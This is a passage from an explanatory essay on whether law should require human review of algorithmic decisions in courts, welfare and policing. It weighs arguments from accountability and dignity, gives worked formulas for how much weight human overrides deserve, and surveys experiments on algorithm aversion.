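They also concede that people review algorithms badly, which weakens the empirical premise. Reviewers defer to the output and give extra weight to the factors it highlights, and anyone who departs from it can expect to be distrusted and asked to justify the decision. A judge who has seen a risk score may therefore pay less attention to a defendant's illness or children than a judge who has not. If so, the case for individual treatment is a better argument for letting someone decide without the tool, or before seeing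 its output, than for adding a reviewer afterwards.

Observers can also find it hard to tell individual treatment from noise, the unwanted variation in judgments of the same or similar cases. Until 2005, American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges grew sharply. Crystal Yang, whose study Huq cites, found that a defendant could receive six months more just for being assigned a harsh judge. Huq treats this as a warning against adding discretion, though he accepts that nobody can call a disparity unwarranted without some view of why we punish.

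Solove and Matsumi see some value in inconsistency, because a bias that varies between deciders does less harm than one that a machine applies to everybody. That is a fair point about a job applicant whom every employer would reject if they all used the same biased tool. It does not help the defendant with the extra six months, since his longer sentence comes from the judge's character rather than his own case.

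### Someone to answer for the decision

*Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes accountability as giving an account of how and why an action occurred. When an agency uses complex probabilistic methods to distribute benefits and burdens, people may worry that a link is missing between the facts and what the agency did. Requiring reasons is one response, but it has limits. For example, a driver caught by a red-light camera cannot reasonably demand a full explanation of the ticket.

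Huq points out that officials often act without giving reasons, as the Supreme Court does when it declines to hear a case. He also argues that an algorithm's designers supply reasons beforehand, through their choice of goals, data and tests. Those reasons explain why the agency uses the tool, but they may not explain why the agency refused a particular claimant.

Some people want not only an explanation but also a person to hold responsible. That people harmed by a decision should have such a person is a moral claim, and software cannot fill that role, almost by definition. Whether the human in the loop can fill it depends on how much control that human has, which is an empirical question.

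The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over the system. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Green's examples of misplaced blame include the first known arrest in the United States to result from faulty facial recognition. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man solely because of a computer match that was clearly wrong. After the press reported the case in 2020, representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. A year later, after the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline, the police chief said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that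 failed. What failed was a horrible investigation".

Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But they had not chosen to use software with low accuracy on Black faces in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, despite many people's opposition. According to Green, the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, and thinks only a ban on police facial recognition would remove the harm.

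Green argues that human oversight creates a false sense of security. Officials who doubt a tool add a reviewer and stop worrying, and the tool goes into use with faults that the reviewer cannot correct. He sees this in *Loomis*, where the court relied on judges' discretion to make a questionable score safe. The worry is plausible, because experiments have found that people use an algorithm more readily once they have some control over its output.

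Promising human review also lets an organisation take credit for a tool without taking responsibility for it. Austria's employment service cited objectivity and precision to justify an algorithm that informs decisions about support for job seekers. When the public objected, the service described the algorithm as merely a second opinion that staff must review.

Green argues that officials who do not trust a tool without frequent overrides should improve it or, if they cannot, stop using it. He gives the same advice about a tool that leaves out something essential to the decision. That may be too strict if the tool is otherwise sound and a reviewer could easily supply the missing fact, because asking her may take less work than rebuilding the tool. Green doubts that people can reliably balance a tool's advice against other facts, but whether they can is an empirical question, and the answer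 could differ between agencies.

Defenders of the requirement can reply that a moral crumple zone is a badly designed job. Reviewers who are held accountable need real authority, and legislators can require that they have it, along with the time and information to use it. The AI Act and Italy's decree already require some of this. In Detroit, however, the officers were not ordered to follow the match, but they had no say in whether the department used the software at all, and a rule about individual decisions cannot give them one. The reply therefore works only if reviewers are accountable for the cases in front of them while managers and vendors remain accountable for the system.

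Green believes that even reliable oversight would make the people in charge less accountable. That depends on whether the law lets them use a reviewer's signature as a defence. Under the Italian decree, an unlawful dismissal is void, and the employer bears the loss no matter which manager signed it.

But once the law holds managers responsible, it may not have to require a reviewer for every case. An agency head can answer for an automated system much as a manufacturer answers for a product. American weapons policy similarly allows a commander's judgment in place of approval for each target.

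### Dignity and judgment by a machine

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judgment on grounds of democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be liable to be judged, a principle they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror could one day be a defendant, so she decides with the thought "there but for the grace of god", and judgment becomes a form of self-rule. Because an algorithm cannot stand trial, they write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges only when it has robot defendants.

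Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, call this a deontic reason, one based on a duty that does not depend on results. It would apply even if machines were demonstrably superior "in every utilitarian sense". They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

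Little of this can be measured. The premise that judges should share the vulnerability of the people they judge is a moral one, and nobody claims that present software shares that vulnerability. The argument becomes partly empirical when Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require that the roles could be inverted in a "meaningful" sense. A wealthy judge is unlikely ever to need food stamps, and a purely formal possibility of reversal may not produce the humility they hope for. The argument also suits some decisions better than others. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson claim only certain spheres for human judgment, and a bank's decision on a loan is hard to regard as self-rule.

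In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that role-reversibility is necessary as long as judges are human, but he treats it as a means to substantive ends that AI judges might achieve in other ways. If its purpose were to restrain spite, for instance, a judge incapable of spite would not need it. This is a good reply to anyone who values role-reversibility for its effects, but Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably reject it because they consider role-reversibility a duty regardless of its effects.

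Huq distrusts appeals to dignity, partly because the word is vague. He cites a survey that found Supreme Court justices using it in five senses. He also challenges the empirical premise, common in such appeals, that a human decider shows more respect for a person than a machine does. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank someone hastily, expose her failings and take a dislike to her, while a machine has no opinion of her. Some users of Woebot, an automated therapist, find it easier to talk to because they do not feel judged. Huq suggests that an algorithm might similarly spare welfare recipients some of the stigma of applying.

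Green cites studies in which people found decisions by algorithms less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. These reactions are some reason to require a human, but Huq thinks that what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation.

Huq replies that nobody is entitled to mercy, so it cannot support a right to a human decision. He and his opponents could both be correct, because a legislature may want someone in the system who can grant mercy even if no defendant has a right to it. Huq argues against an individual right, and he accepts that human decisions can be useful in the design of institutions, for example because they leave room for the law to develop. Some human-in-the-loop requirements, such as Article 14 of the AI Act, give individuals no right to a human decision. His objections to such a right do not apply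 to these rules, although his claims about accuracy do.

### Two imaginary reviewers

A welfare agency might use software to decide claims and have a reviewer who has full power to reverse its decisions but would agree with any of them. The agency would reach the same decisions without her, so she would catch no errors and treat nobody as an individual. Her name would be on the file, but if a claimant asked her to explain a refusal, she could only repeat the software's reasons, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument from role-reversibility doesn't justify her role either, because it concerns the act of judgment and she performs none.

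She might still meet the claimants and listen to them kindly. Huq mentions research by Tom Tyler that links the chance to be heard with later obedience to the law, though other scholars dispute the evidence. But the claimants' hearing could not affect the result, and they would have reason to feel insulted if they found out.

Suppose instead that she reads every file, would reverse a wrong decision, and has agreed so far because the software has been right. Her record is the same, yet all four reasons for requiring a human can still hold. She guards against a failure that has not yet happened, she has considered every claimant, and she can defend each decision as her own. The agency could find out which kind of reviewer it employs by adding a few deliberately wrong decisions to the files she reviews.

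It is harder to justify keeping a reviewer whose every change makes the decision worse. She can't be kept for catching errors, and whether individual treatment is reason enough depends on what "worse" means. If it means only that more people miss their court dates, a judge who releases a high-risk mother for her children's sake may do worse by that measure and still decide well, so Solove and Matsumi's argument about values still holds. If "worse" covers everything that matters about the outcome, including the effect on the children, individual attention has not helped the people concerned. The attention may still have value in itself, but that is a separate argument, based on dignity.

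Accountability still seems to be a reason for requiring a human, since this reviewer has authority, acts on reasons and can explain them. But an agency that takes accountability seriously has to respond to her record, and the obvious response is to stop her from changing decisions, which would leave her able only to agree. So accountability can justify giving someone the power to change decisions before anybody knows how well she will use it, and perhaps while she learns, but not letting her keep it indefinitely once her record is known and she shows no sign of improving.

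Evidence that a machine decides better does not weaken the case for a duty of role-reversibility, because its defenders already grant that the machine may be superior. But other people bear the consequences. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 pretrial cases and overrides 50 recommendations to release, each time jailing someone who would have returned to court. All 1,000 defendants had a human judge, and 50 went to jail as a result. No one can show with statistics that this trade-off is wrong, but anyone who defends it should be ready to say whether 50 is too many and, if not, whether 200 would be. The court could let defendants choose, but if the requirement expresses the equality of citizens, they may not be entitled to waive it. Italy's decree does not let employees waive its requirement.

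Evidence about accuracy can refute the claim that reviewers correct more errors than they cause. It can also refute the argument for individual treatment where that argument depends on better predictions. It cannot refute the arguments from accountability and dignity, but it can show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by requiring a human for those reasons. Evidence about what power reviewers have and who takes the blame can show that a particular reviewer makes nobody accountable.

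Requiring a human sometimes sacrifices little accuracy, as in the many comparisons where people predicted about as well as the formula, but it can sacrifice a lot. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. People went back to choosing where to dig, and they found defective pipes far less often. Nobody's dignity seems to have depended on how the city made that choice, and the change probably left more bad pipes in the ground.

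## What it means to give human input too much weight

Flint replaced an algorithm with people, but most human-in-the-loop requirements keep the algorithm and let a person adjust its output. That person has too much influence if giving them less would make errors smaller or less harmful. A formula can determine this for numerical estimates, and a simple test can do so for yes-or-no decisions. Both measure only the quality of outcomes, not accountability or dignity.

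### Combining two estimates

The judge in the earlier example sees a risk score of 20 per cent, thinks the risk is 60 per cent and settles on 50 per cent. Suppose the judge's estimates and the tool's are both unbiased, meaning neither runs too high or too low on average over many cases. Suppose also that the judge's errors have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, of 20 percentage points, and the tool's have one of 10.

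Let *h* be the human's standard deviation, *a* the algorithm's, and *c* the covariance of their errors, which is the correlation between the errors multiplied by *a* and *h*. The average squared error is smallest when

human weight = (*a*² − *c*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2*c*)

and the algorithm's estimate gets the remaining weight. Bates and Granger derived this in 1969 for pairs of forecasts, and Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explore its stranger consequences. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for several weights the judge might use.

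| Weight on the judge's estimate | Typical error if the errors are independent | Typical error if their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tool alone) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.75 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
| 1 (judge alone) | 20.0 | 20.0 |

With independent errors, *c* is zero and the best human weight is 100/500, or 0.2. The judge's errors are twice as large as the tool's, but giving the judge's opinion a small weight still improves the estimate because the two sometimes err in opposite directions. The judge should have moved from 20 per cent to 28 per cent. Equal weights are less accurate than the tool alone. The judge's actual weight of three quarters is much less accurate than the tool alone, but still more accurate than the judge alone. A court could therefore truthfully report that the tool had improved the judge's estimates without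 noticing that the tool would have been more accurate by itself.

The combination is exactly as accurate as the tool alone when the judge's weight is 0.4. This break-even weight is always twice the best weight, here 0.2, because the squared error rises equally fast on both sides of its minimum. A judge with a weight of 0.3 therefore has too much influence for the best accuracy, but removing the judge would still make the estimates worse.

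Correlation between the errors reduces what the judge can add. At a correlation of 0.5, *c* is also 100, so the best human weight is zero, as it is whenever the correlation equals the algorithm's standard deviation divided by the human's. Above that point the best weight is negative. At a correlation of 0.8 it is minus one third, which would lower the estimate for this defendant from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent, away from the judge's 60. This is because both estimates probably err on the same side and the judge's errs by more, so the gap between them gives some indication of how far to correct the tool. No court is likely to adopt such a rule. Radchenko and colleagues also warn that when two highly correlated forecasts are similarly accurate, a small mistake in measuring their accuracy can change the weights greatly.

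It is optimistic to assume that a judge and a tool are independent when they use the same case file. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, forecasts usually use overlapping information, and combining them is unlikely to help much when the overlap is large. But people and machines do not always make the same mistakes. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) reports that adding a person's labels to an image classifier's output often made the output significantly more accurate, even when the person was less accurate than the classifier.

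The review also notes that nobody knows *a*, *h* and *c* exactly, and that errors in estimating them can reduce accuracy so much that a plain average of the forecasts often beats supposedly optimal weights. But giving the human and the algorithm equal weight works only if they are roughly equally accurate. With independent errors, averaging beats the tool alone only when the human's errors are less than about 1.7 times as large as the tool's. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1.3.

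Bias also changes the weights. If the tool is out of date and its scores are now 10 points too low on average, an unbiased judge with independent errors should get a weight of 0.33 instead of 0.2. If the tool is unbiased and the judge is 10 points too pessimistic about defendants, the judge's weight should fall to 0.17.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Many reviewers give no number of their own and only accept or override the algorithm's decision. Their judgment therefore gets all the weight or none in any one case, and the effect of review depends on which cases they override. Review reduces errors only if the share of the algorithm's errors that the reviewer catches, divided by the share of its correct outputs that she overturns, exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the algorithm's error rate. This threshold is 9 at an error rate of 10 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent.

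Suppose a tool decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer overrides 150 of its decisions, and 60 of her overrides are right. She has caught 60 per cent of the errors and overturned 90 of the 900 correct decisions, which is 10 per cent. The ratio of those two rates is 6, below the 9 she would need to break even. Forty of the tool's errors remain and she has added 90, so the agency now makes 130 errors instead of 100.

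This reviewer has some skill, since the decisions she overrides are wrong 40 per cent of the time, four times the tool's overall rate. But overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right, so hers add errors on balance. With the same skill she would improve a worse tool. If it got 200 claims wrong, she would correct 120 of them and introduce 80 new errors, leaving 160. She helps whenever the tool errs in more than one case in seven. If an agency buys a better tool and keeps the same reviewers, their review can therefore go from useful to harmful even though they work exactly as before.

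*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches for cues that something has gone wrong. An overseer can object more readily, or can get better at telling bad cases from good ones. Encouraging staff to override more often mostly makes them object more readily. This raises the rates at which they object to bad cases and to good ones, and usually lowers the ratio of the first rate to the second. To improve the ratio, an agency has to help reviewers notice the right cues, and the paper lists badly designed interfaces and too little time among the obstacles.

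An agency cannot apply the test unless it knows how often its tool is wrong or how often its reviewers' overrides are right. In the 1950s, Meehl similarly complained that publications on psychological tests almost never gave base rates, the shares of patients who had each condition. Readers could therefore hardly tell whether a test led to more correct decisions than base rates alone would have.

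### When some errors matter more

The test changes if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a legislature considers a wrongful refusal of benefits three times as bad as a wrongful approval. The reviewer's 150 overrides might then consist of two groups:

| | Right | Wrong | Effect on total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals she changed to approvals | 50 | 50 | 150 removed, 50 added |
| Approvals she changed to refusals | 10 | 40 | 10 removed, 120 added |

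The unit of harm here is one wrongful approval. In total, her overrides add 170 units of harm and remove 160. If the agency had let her change only refusals, she would have reduced the harm by 100 units. The number of errors would still have been 100, because she would have replaced 50 wrongful refusals with 50 wrongful approvals.

If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong approval, changing a refusal to an approval is worthwhile when the chance that the change is right exceeds one in four. Changing an approval to a refusal requires a chance above three in four. For a reviewer who sees only refusals, the ratio she has to exceed falls to (1 − *e*)/3*e*, where *e* is now the share of refusals that are wrong. If 10 per cent of them are wrong, her ratio has to exceed 3 instead of 9. This is the arithmetic behind California's rule that a doctor must review an insurer's refusals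 but not its approvals. It does not support letting a reviewer overturn decisions both ways, unless her judgment is much better in the direction where mistakes do more harm.

The factor of three is a value judgment, and a defender of human review could choose a factor large enough to justify having almost anyone review refusals. Anyone who counts some errors as worse than others should therefore state the factor before looking at the results.

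### Counting the same evidence twice

So far the weights have been given, but people have to choose them, and they may choose badly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who has some information of her own and then receives an AI system's recommendation. They show that

gain from the advice = value of the added information − penalty for misusing it.

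The value of the added information is how much the advice would help a perfect reasoner who started with what the person already knew. The penalty is the average gap between the perfect reasoner's decision and the person's actual one. Both use the same measure of loss, such as squared error. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person would have decided better without the advice. The penalty is zero for a perfect reasoner, so advice can never hurt her.

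The misuse they study is correlation neglect, or treating shared evidence as if it were independent. In one of their medical examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from only one of them raises the probability of disease to 6.5 per cent, but flags from both raise it to 83 per cent if they draw on separate evidence. If both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds little, and a doctor who still concludes that the patient is probably ill has counted the shadow twice. Agarwal and co-authors found this error among radiologists, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

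The doctor can make this mistake even if she doesn't think she is better than the machine. She can judge the accuracy of both correctly and still give her own evidence too much weight, because it affects her decision twice, once through her own reading and again through the system's recommendation.

To study the effect of overlap, Amin and colleagues suppose that the truth is a number and that the human and the AI each average a set of equally informative cues about it. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. Suppose the human has 12 cues, general background knowledge is worth another 12, and two thirds of the AI's cues are ones the human has too. If background knowledge alone gives an average squared error of 1, their formulas give these errors:

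| Cues the AI uses (shared with the human) | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, neglecting the overlap | Human with AI, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (4) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 12 (8) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 15 (10) | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

The weakest AI makes this human perform slightly worse. Its advice would improve a perfect reasoner's performance by 0.017, but double counting lowers the human's by 0.024. At 12 cues, the human and the AI together beat either alone, which is called complementarity. At 15 cues, the AI should decide alone, although the human would still add something if she allowed for the overlap.

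Automation overtakes assistance because the human keeps adding her own evidence to the AI's recommendation. As the AI improves, its recommendation needs less correction from what she knows, but she still treats her view as a separate source. Her assisted decisions improve from row to row, but the AI's improve faster. When she and the AI share less than half of the AI's cues, advice always improves her decisions, and the point at which the AI should decide alone comes later. When they share more than half, advice from a weak AI makes her decisions worse. In this example, assistance is never the best of the three arrangements once the overlap exceeds three quarters.

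Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not, which is a stronger claim than their model supports for any particular job. The AI may run out of facts it can obtain before it reaches the point where it should decide alone, and if the human's evidence doesn't overlap with the AI's, no such point exists. The model also leaves out overconfidence and algorithm aversion, which could make that point arrive sooner. They leave measuring the overlap in real work to future research, so nobody can yet use the model to tell whether a given court or hospital has passed that point.

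Their remedies would keep people useful for longer. Developers could train systems to predict what the human is likely to miss, and employers could train staff to recognise which parts of a recommendation are new to them. The model implies that a law requiring a person to make the final decision may improve decisions when it passes but worsen them ten years later.

### A decider with different aims

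*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) describes a person who combines an algorithm's prediction with his own information perfectly, but whose goals differ from those of the agency he works for. Xu's example is a social worker who investigates too few reports of child abuse because investigations take effort.

Suppose the agency wants an investigation whenever the probability of abuse is above 30 per cent, and the worker prefers to investigate only above 60 per cent. Between 30 and 60 per cent they disagree. The algorithm puts a family at 70 per cent, so on that prediction alone both would investigate. The worker then learns something that the algorithm lacks, and what happens depends on how informative it is:

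- If it can move his estimate only to 65 or 75 per cent, he investigates either way, and the agency neither gains nor loses by leaving the decision to him.
- If it can move his estimate to 50 or 90 per cent, he drops the case at 50. The agency would have investigated, so it would have done better to act on the algorithm's prediction.
- If it can move his estimate to 20 or 95 per cent, he drops the case at 20, and the agency would agree. Leaving the decision to him now helps.

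The middle worker knows more than the first but serves the agency worse. Xu proves that handing over a decision strictly benefits the agency only if the human's information could lead him to decide either way and the agency, knowing what he knew, would have made the same decision each time. An agency that can choose case by case when to hand over never loses from having a better-informed human, because it can keep the decision when their aims are likely to clash. An agency that must always hand over cannot do this, so Xu finds that requiring a human to decide makes the decision worse in some cases, unless their aims coincide or the human's information can settle the matter completely.

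The result concerns some cases, not the average over all of them, so a requirement might still do more good than harm overall. Xu also reads too much into Article 14 of the EU's AI Act by treating it as a requirement always to hand over to a human, when monitoring can be enough to comply.

"Worse" in this model means worse for the agency, and the mathematics doesn't show that the agency's aims are right. A city might set its tool to detain any defendant whose risk of missing court exceeds 20 per cent, while a judge with equally good information releases people with a risk of up to 40 per cent because she counts the harm to their children. The city will see many overrides, but they arise because she disagrees with it about what matters, not because she overrates her forecasts. The law has to decide whose view prevails.

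A court could ask judges to record a probability as well as a decision, to distinguish giving their own judgment too much weight from having different aims. If a judge's probabilities are less accurate than the tool's and she departs far from its score to follow them, she is giving her own judgment too much weight. If her probabilities are accurate and her decisions still differ, her aims explain the difference.

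### Private information and noise

A large override can also be correct because the person has private information, or relevant facts the algorithm lacks. For example, a judge may know that a defendant missed an earlier court date because he was in hospital. If the judge's estimates in such cases are typically off by 5 points and the tool's by 20, and their errors are independent, the best weight for the judge's estimate is 0.94, compared with 0.2 in an ordinary case. Because the right weight varies from case to case, a judge's average weight is weak evidence of whether she relies too much on her own view.

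Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, find that under their assumptions the best rule is to follow either the human or the algorithm, whichever makes smaller errors in each kind of case, but they doubt that people do this. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to mix their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. This increased their prediction errors by 20 to 61 per cent.

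In the judge's case, suppose one defendant in ten has a hidden fact like the hospital stay. The best single weight for her own view across all cases is then about 0.26. Using it does almost no harm to ordinary estimates, but it leaves a typical error of 15 points for defendants with a hidden fact, when the judge could have got within 5. She therefore gives her own view slightly too much weight in most cases and far too little when there is a hidden fact. Telling her to trust the tool more would improve the ordinary estimates but worsen those for defendants with a hidden fact.

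People can believe they have found a decisive fact when they have not. Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote that clinicians "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries). As Xu acknowledges, it is hard to tell bias from private information using only a record of decisions. The record shows the override but not what the person knew.

Noise is a separate problem. A reviewer may give her opinion the right weight on average and still decide badly because her opinion changes with her mood or the previous case. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. If she reversed one in twenty of its decisions at random, she would correct 5 errors and add 45, for a total of 140. She has no particular faith in her own judgment, so telling her to trust it less would not address the cause.

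Random variation in the judge's estimates reduces the weight they deserve. Suppose her typical error of 20 points combines random variation of 16 points with other errors of 12 (16² + 12² = 20²). If she always gave the same estimate for the same facts, her typical error would fall to 12, and the best weight on her estimate would rise from 0.2 to 0.41. Before concluding that its judges have too much influence, a court could try to make their estimates more consistent, for instance by averaging those of several judges.

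Another remedy is to stop asking people for judgments the algorithm can make without them. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking someone for a complete forecast with asking only how far their private information should change the algorithm's forecast. The paper's theory predicts that the complete forecast will be less accurate, because people make random errors when they interpret data the algorithm has already used. Experiments with students and online workers supported this prediction. In the theory, the advantage of asking only for the adjustment disappears if the forecaster is perfectly consistent, and it shrinks if people are also erratic in judging what their private information is worth.

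## Experiments on advice from algorithms

Researchers can test whether people give an algorithm's advice the right weight by asking them to make forecasts, showing them the advice and paying them for accuracy. Most participants are students or online workers, so the results are better evidence of how people tend to use such advice than of how well any particular court or hospital uses it.

### Weight on advice

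In the standard experiment, a participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the participant moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The judge who thought a defendant's risk was 60 per cent, saw a score of 20 per cent and settled on 50 per cent moved 10 of a possible 40 points, so the weight was 0.25. Given the errors assumed in that example, the best weight was 0.8.

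Researchers seldom know enough about the errors to calculate the best weight exactly, but the formula for combining two estimates gives a minimum. If the algorithm's typical error is smaller than the person's, the best weight on the algorithm is more than one half, however correlated their errors are. People advised by a more accurate source should therefore move more than halfway towards its estimate on average, unless they know something relevant that the source lacks. In most of these experiments the algorithm is more accurate and the participants have no private information, so one half is a useful benchmark.

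Green and Chen measured weights in a similar way in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (March 2019). They built one tool that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest before trial, and another that predicts whether a borrower will default. Online workers made their own predictions, with 1,156 workers judging defendants and 732 judging borrowers. Each worker read 40 short profiles, which contained all the facts the tool used, and gave a probability for each in steps of ten percentage points. Each prediction scored 1 minus the square of its distance from the outcome, so higher was better, and the workers' bonuses depended on their scores.

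| Condition | Average score, defendants | Average score, borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Tool's prediction shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, then the tool's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool's prediction shown, outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Advice usually helped, but people with advice did worse than the tool alone in every condition. For defendants, anyone who answers 50 per cent every time scores exactly 0.75, which is what the unaided workers achieved. About 32 per cent of the defendants in the sample missed court or were arrested again, so someone who knew this and answered 30 per cent every time would have scored about 0.78. The workers who were simply shown the tool's prediction did slightly worse than that, although they had read about each defendant.

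In most conditions the workers made no first estimate, so Green and Chen instead used the average prediction that unaided workers had made about the same person. They left out cases in which this average was within 5 points of the tool's prediction, because the weight becomes erratic when the distance is small. For example, a worker who starts 1 point from the advice and moves 2 points in its direction has a weight of 2.

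When the tool predicted a higher risk than unaided workers did, workers who were simply shown its prediction gave it an average weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Unless the tool was unusually poor in these cases, both weights were too low, and the weight for white defendants was far too low. The same warning therefore raised the estimated risk of black defendants much more than that of white defendants. A single average weight for all defendants would have hidden this difference.

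Workers made worse predictions when they were shown the outcomes. Each outcome was all or nothing, and after seeing the first one, many workers started to predict 0 or 100 per cent. For defendants, the share of predictions that matched the tool's fell from 43 per cent on the first case to an average of 26 per cent on the rest.

### Abandoning an algorithm after an error

People may give algorithms' advice low weight partly because they forgive human mistakes more readily than mechanical ones. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in *Algorithm Aversion* with five studies in which participants had to bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model. In one study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about each of several past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the applicant's performance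 as a percentile among classmates. The model used the same facts.

Some participants began by making 15 forecasts and learning how far off they were. Others watched the model make 15 forecasts, or saw both sets, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants.

All participants would have done better on average by choosing the model. In the business school task, the human forecasters' errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's. In another task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, their errors were 90 to 97 per cent larger. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

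Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both forecasters make predictions, and 83 per cent of them saw the model do better. As a group, the 741 were still among the least likely to choose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at participants who had seen the model do better, although in one of the four studies the difference was too small to rule out chance.

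Participants who had seen only the model's forecasts could reasonably have lost confidence in it, since the instructions had called it sophisticated and it missed by 22 or 23 percentiles on average in the business school task. But those who had seen both sets of forecasts knew that the human ones were usually worse. In the first study, average confidence in the model, rated on a five-point scale, was 3.0 in the control group and 2.5 among participants who had seen only the model's forecasts. People who had seen their own larger errors were not significantly less confident in themselves. Even among participants who were equally confident in both forecasters, most bet on the human.

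Self-regard seems to be part of the explanation. More people bet on the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts than when it was their own, though this compares separate studies. People were also less likely to choose the model when they could earn the bonus with a forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, because the easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts.

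Betting on their own forecasts in the first study also cost participants only 40 cents on average, and some may have thought that a fair price for making the forecasts themselves. A judge who prefers their own forecast to a better one loses even less, since the defendant bears the consequences.

### The opposite preference

People are generally willing to use algorithms at first. Most participants in the 2015 studies chose the model when they had no information about its performance. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person. They also complain that others cite the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err.

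The two findings are compatible because they describe people with different experience. Someone who has never used a tool may expect a great deal from it, while someone who has watched it make mistakes may trust it too little. This could be a problem for institutions, since anyone who works with a tool long enough will see it fail. They may also see a biased sample of its failures. A judge will probably hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but cannot find out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. A lender learns which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

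*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists five main reasons why people resist algorithms. People want control over their own choices. They may have a moral or emotional objection to judgment by a machine, or believe that certain experts know things that no algorithm does. They may not understand why algorithms perform well. And they react more strongly to a machine's error than to a person's, the effect Dietvorst and colleagues found.

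Only some of these are mistakes. A person who plans a holiday without an app, one of Sunstein and Gaffe's examples, may enjoy the planning. Experts sometimes do have special knowledge, and that is a good reason to discount the algorithm. Sunstein and Gaffe note that writers also use the phrase "algorithm aversion" when nobody knows whether the algorithm or the person is more accurate, and even when the person is more accurate. They accept that people appear to be right to prefer the human in the last case.

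Giving an algorithm's advice little weight does not by itself show that someone misjudges the algorithm's accuracy. Experimenters can narrow down the explanations by asking for confidence ratings, as Dietvorst and colleagues did, or by varying how much control participants have.

### The effect of a little control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student. Participants could use a model's forecasts, and they knew in advance that these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use either the model's forecasts unchanged or only their own, 32 per cent chose the model. That share rose to 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 per cent when they could overrule half the forecasts completely.

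A second study, with 816 online workers, reduced how much people could adjust a model's forecasts. When they could not change the forecasts at all, 47 per cent chose to use the model. The share rose to 71 per cent when the limit was either 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68 per cent when it was 2. Those who could adjust by up to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.3 on average.

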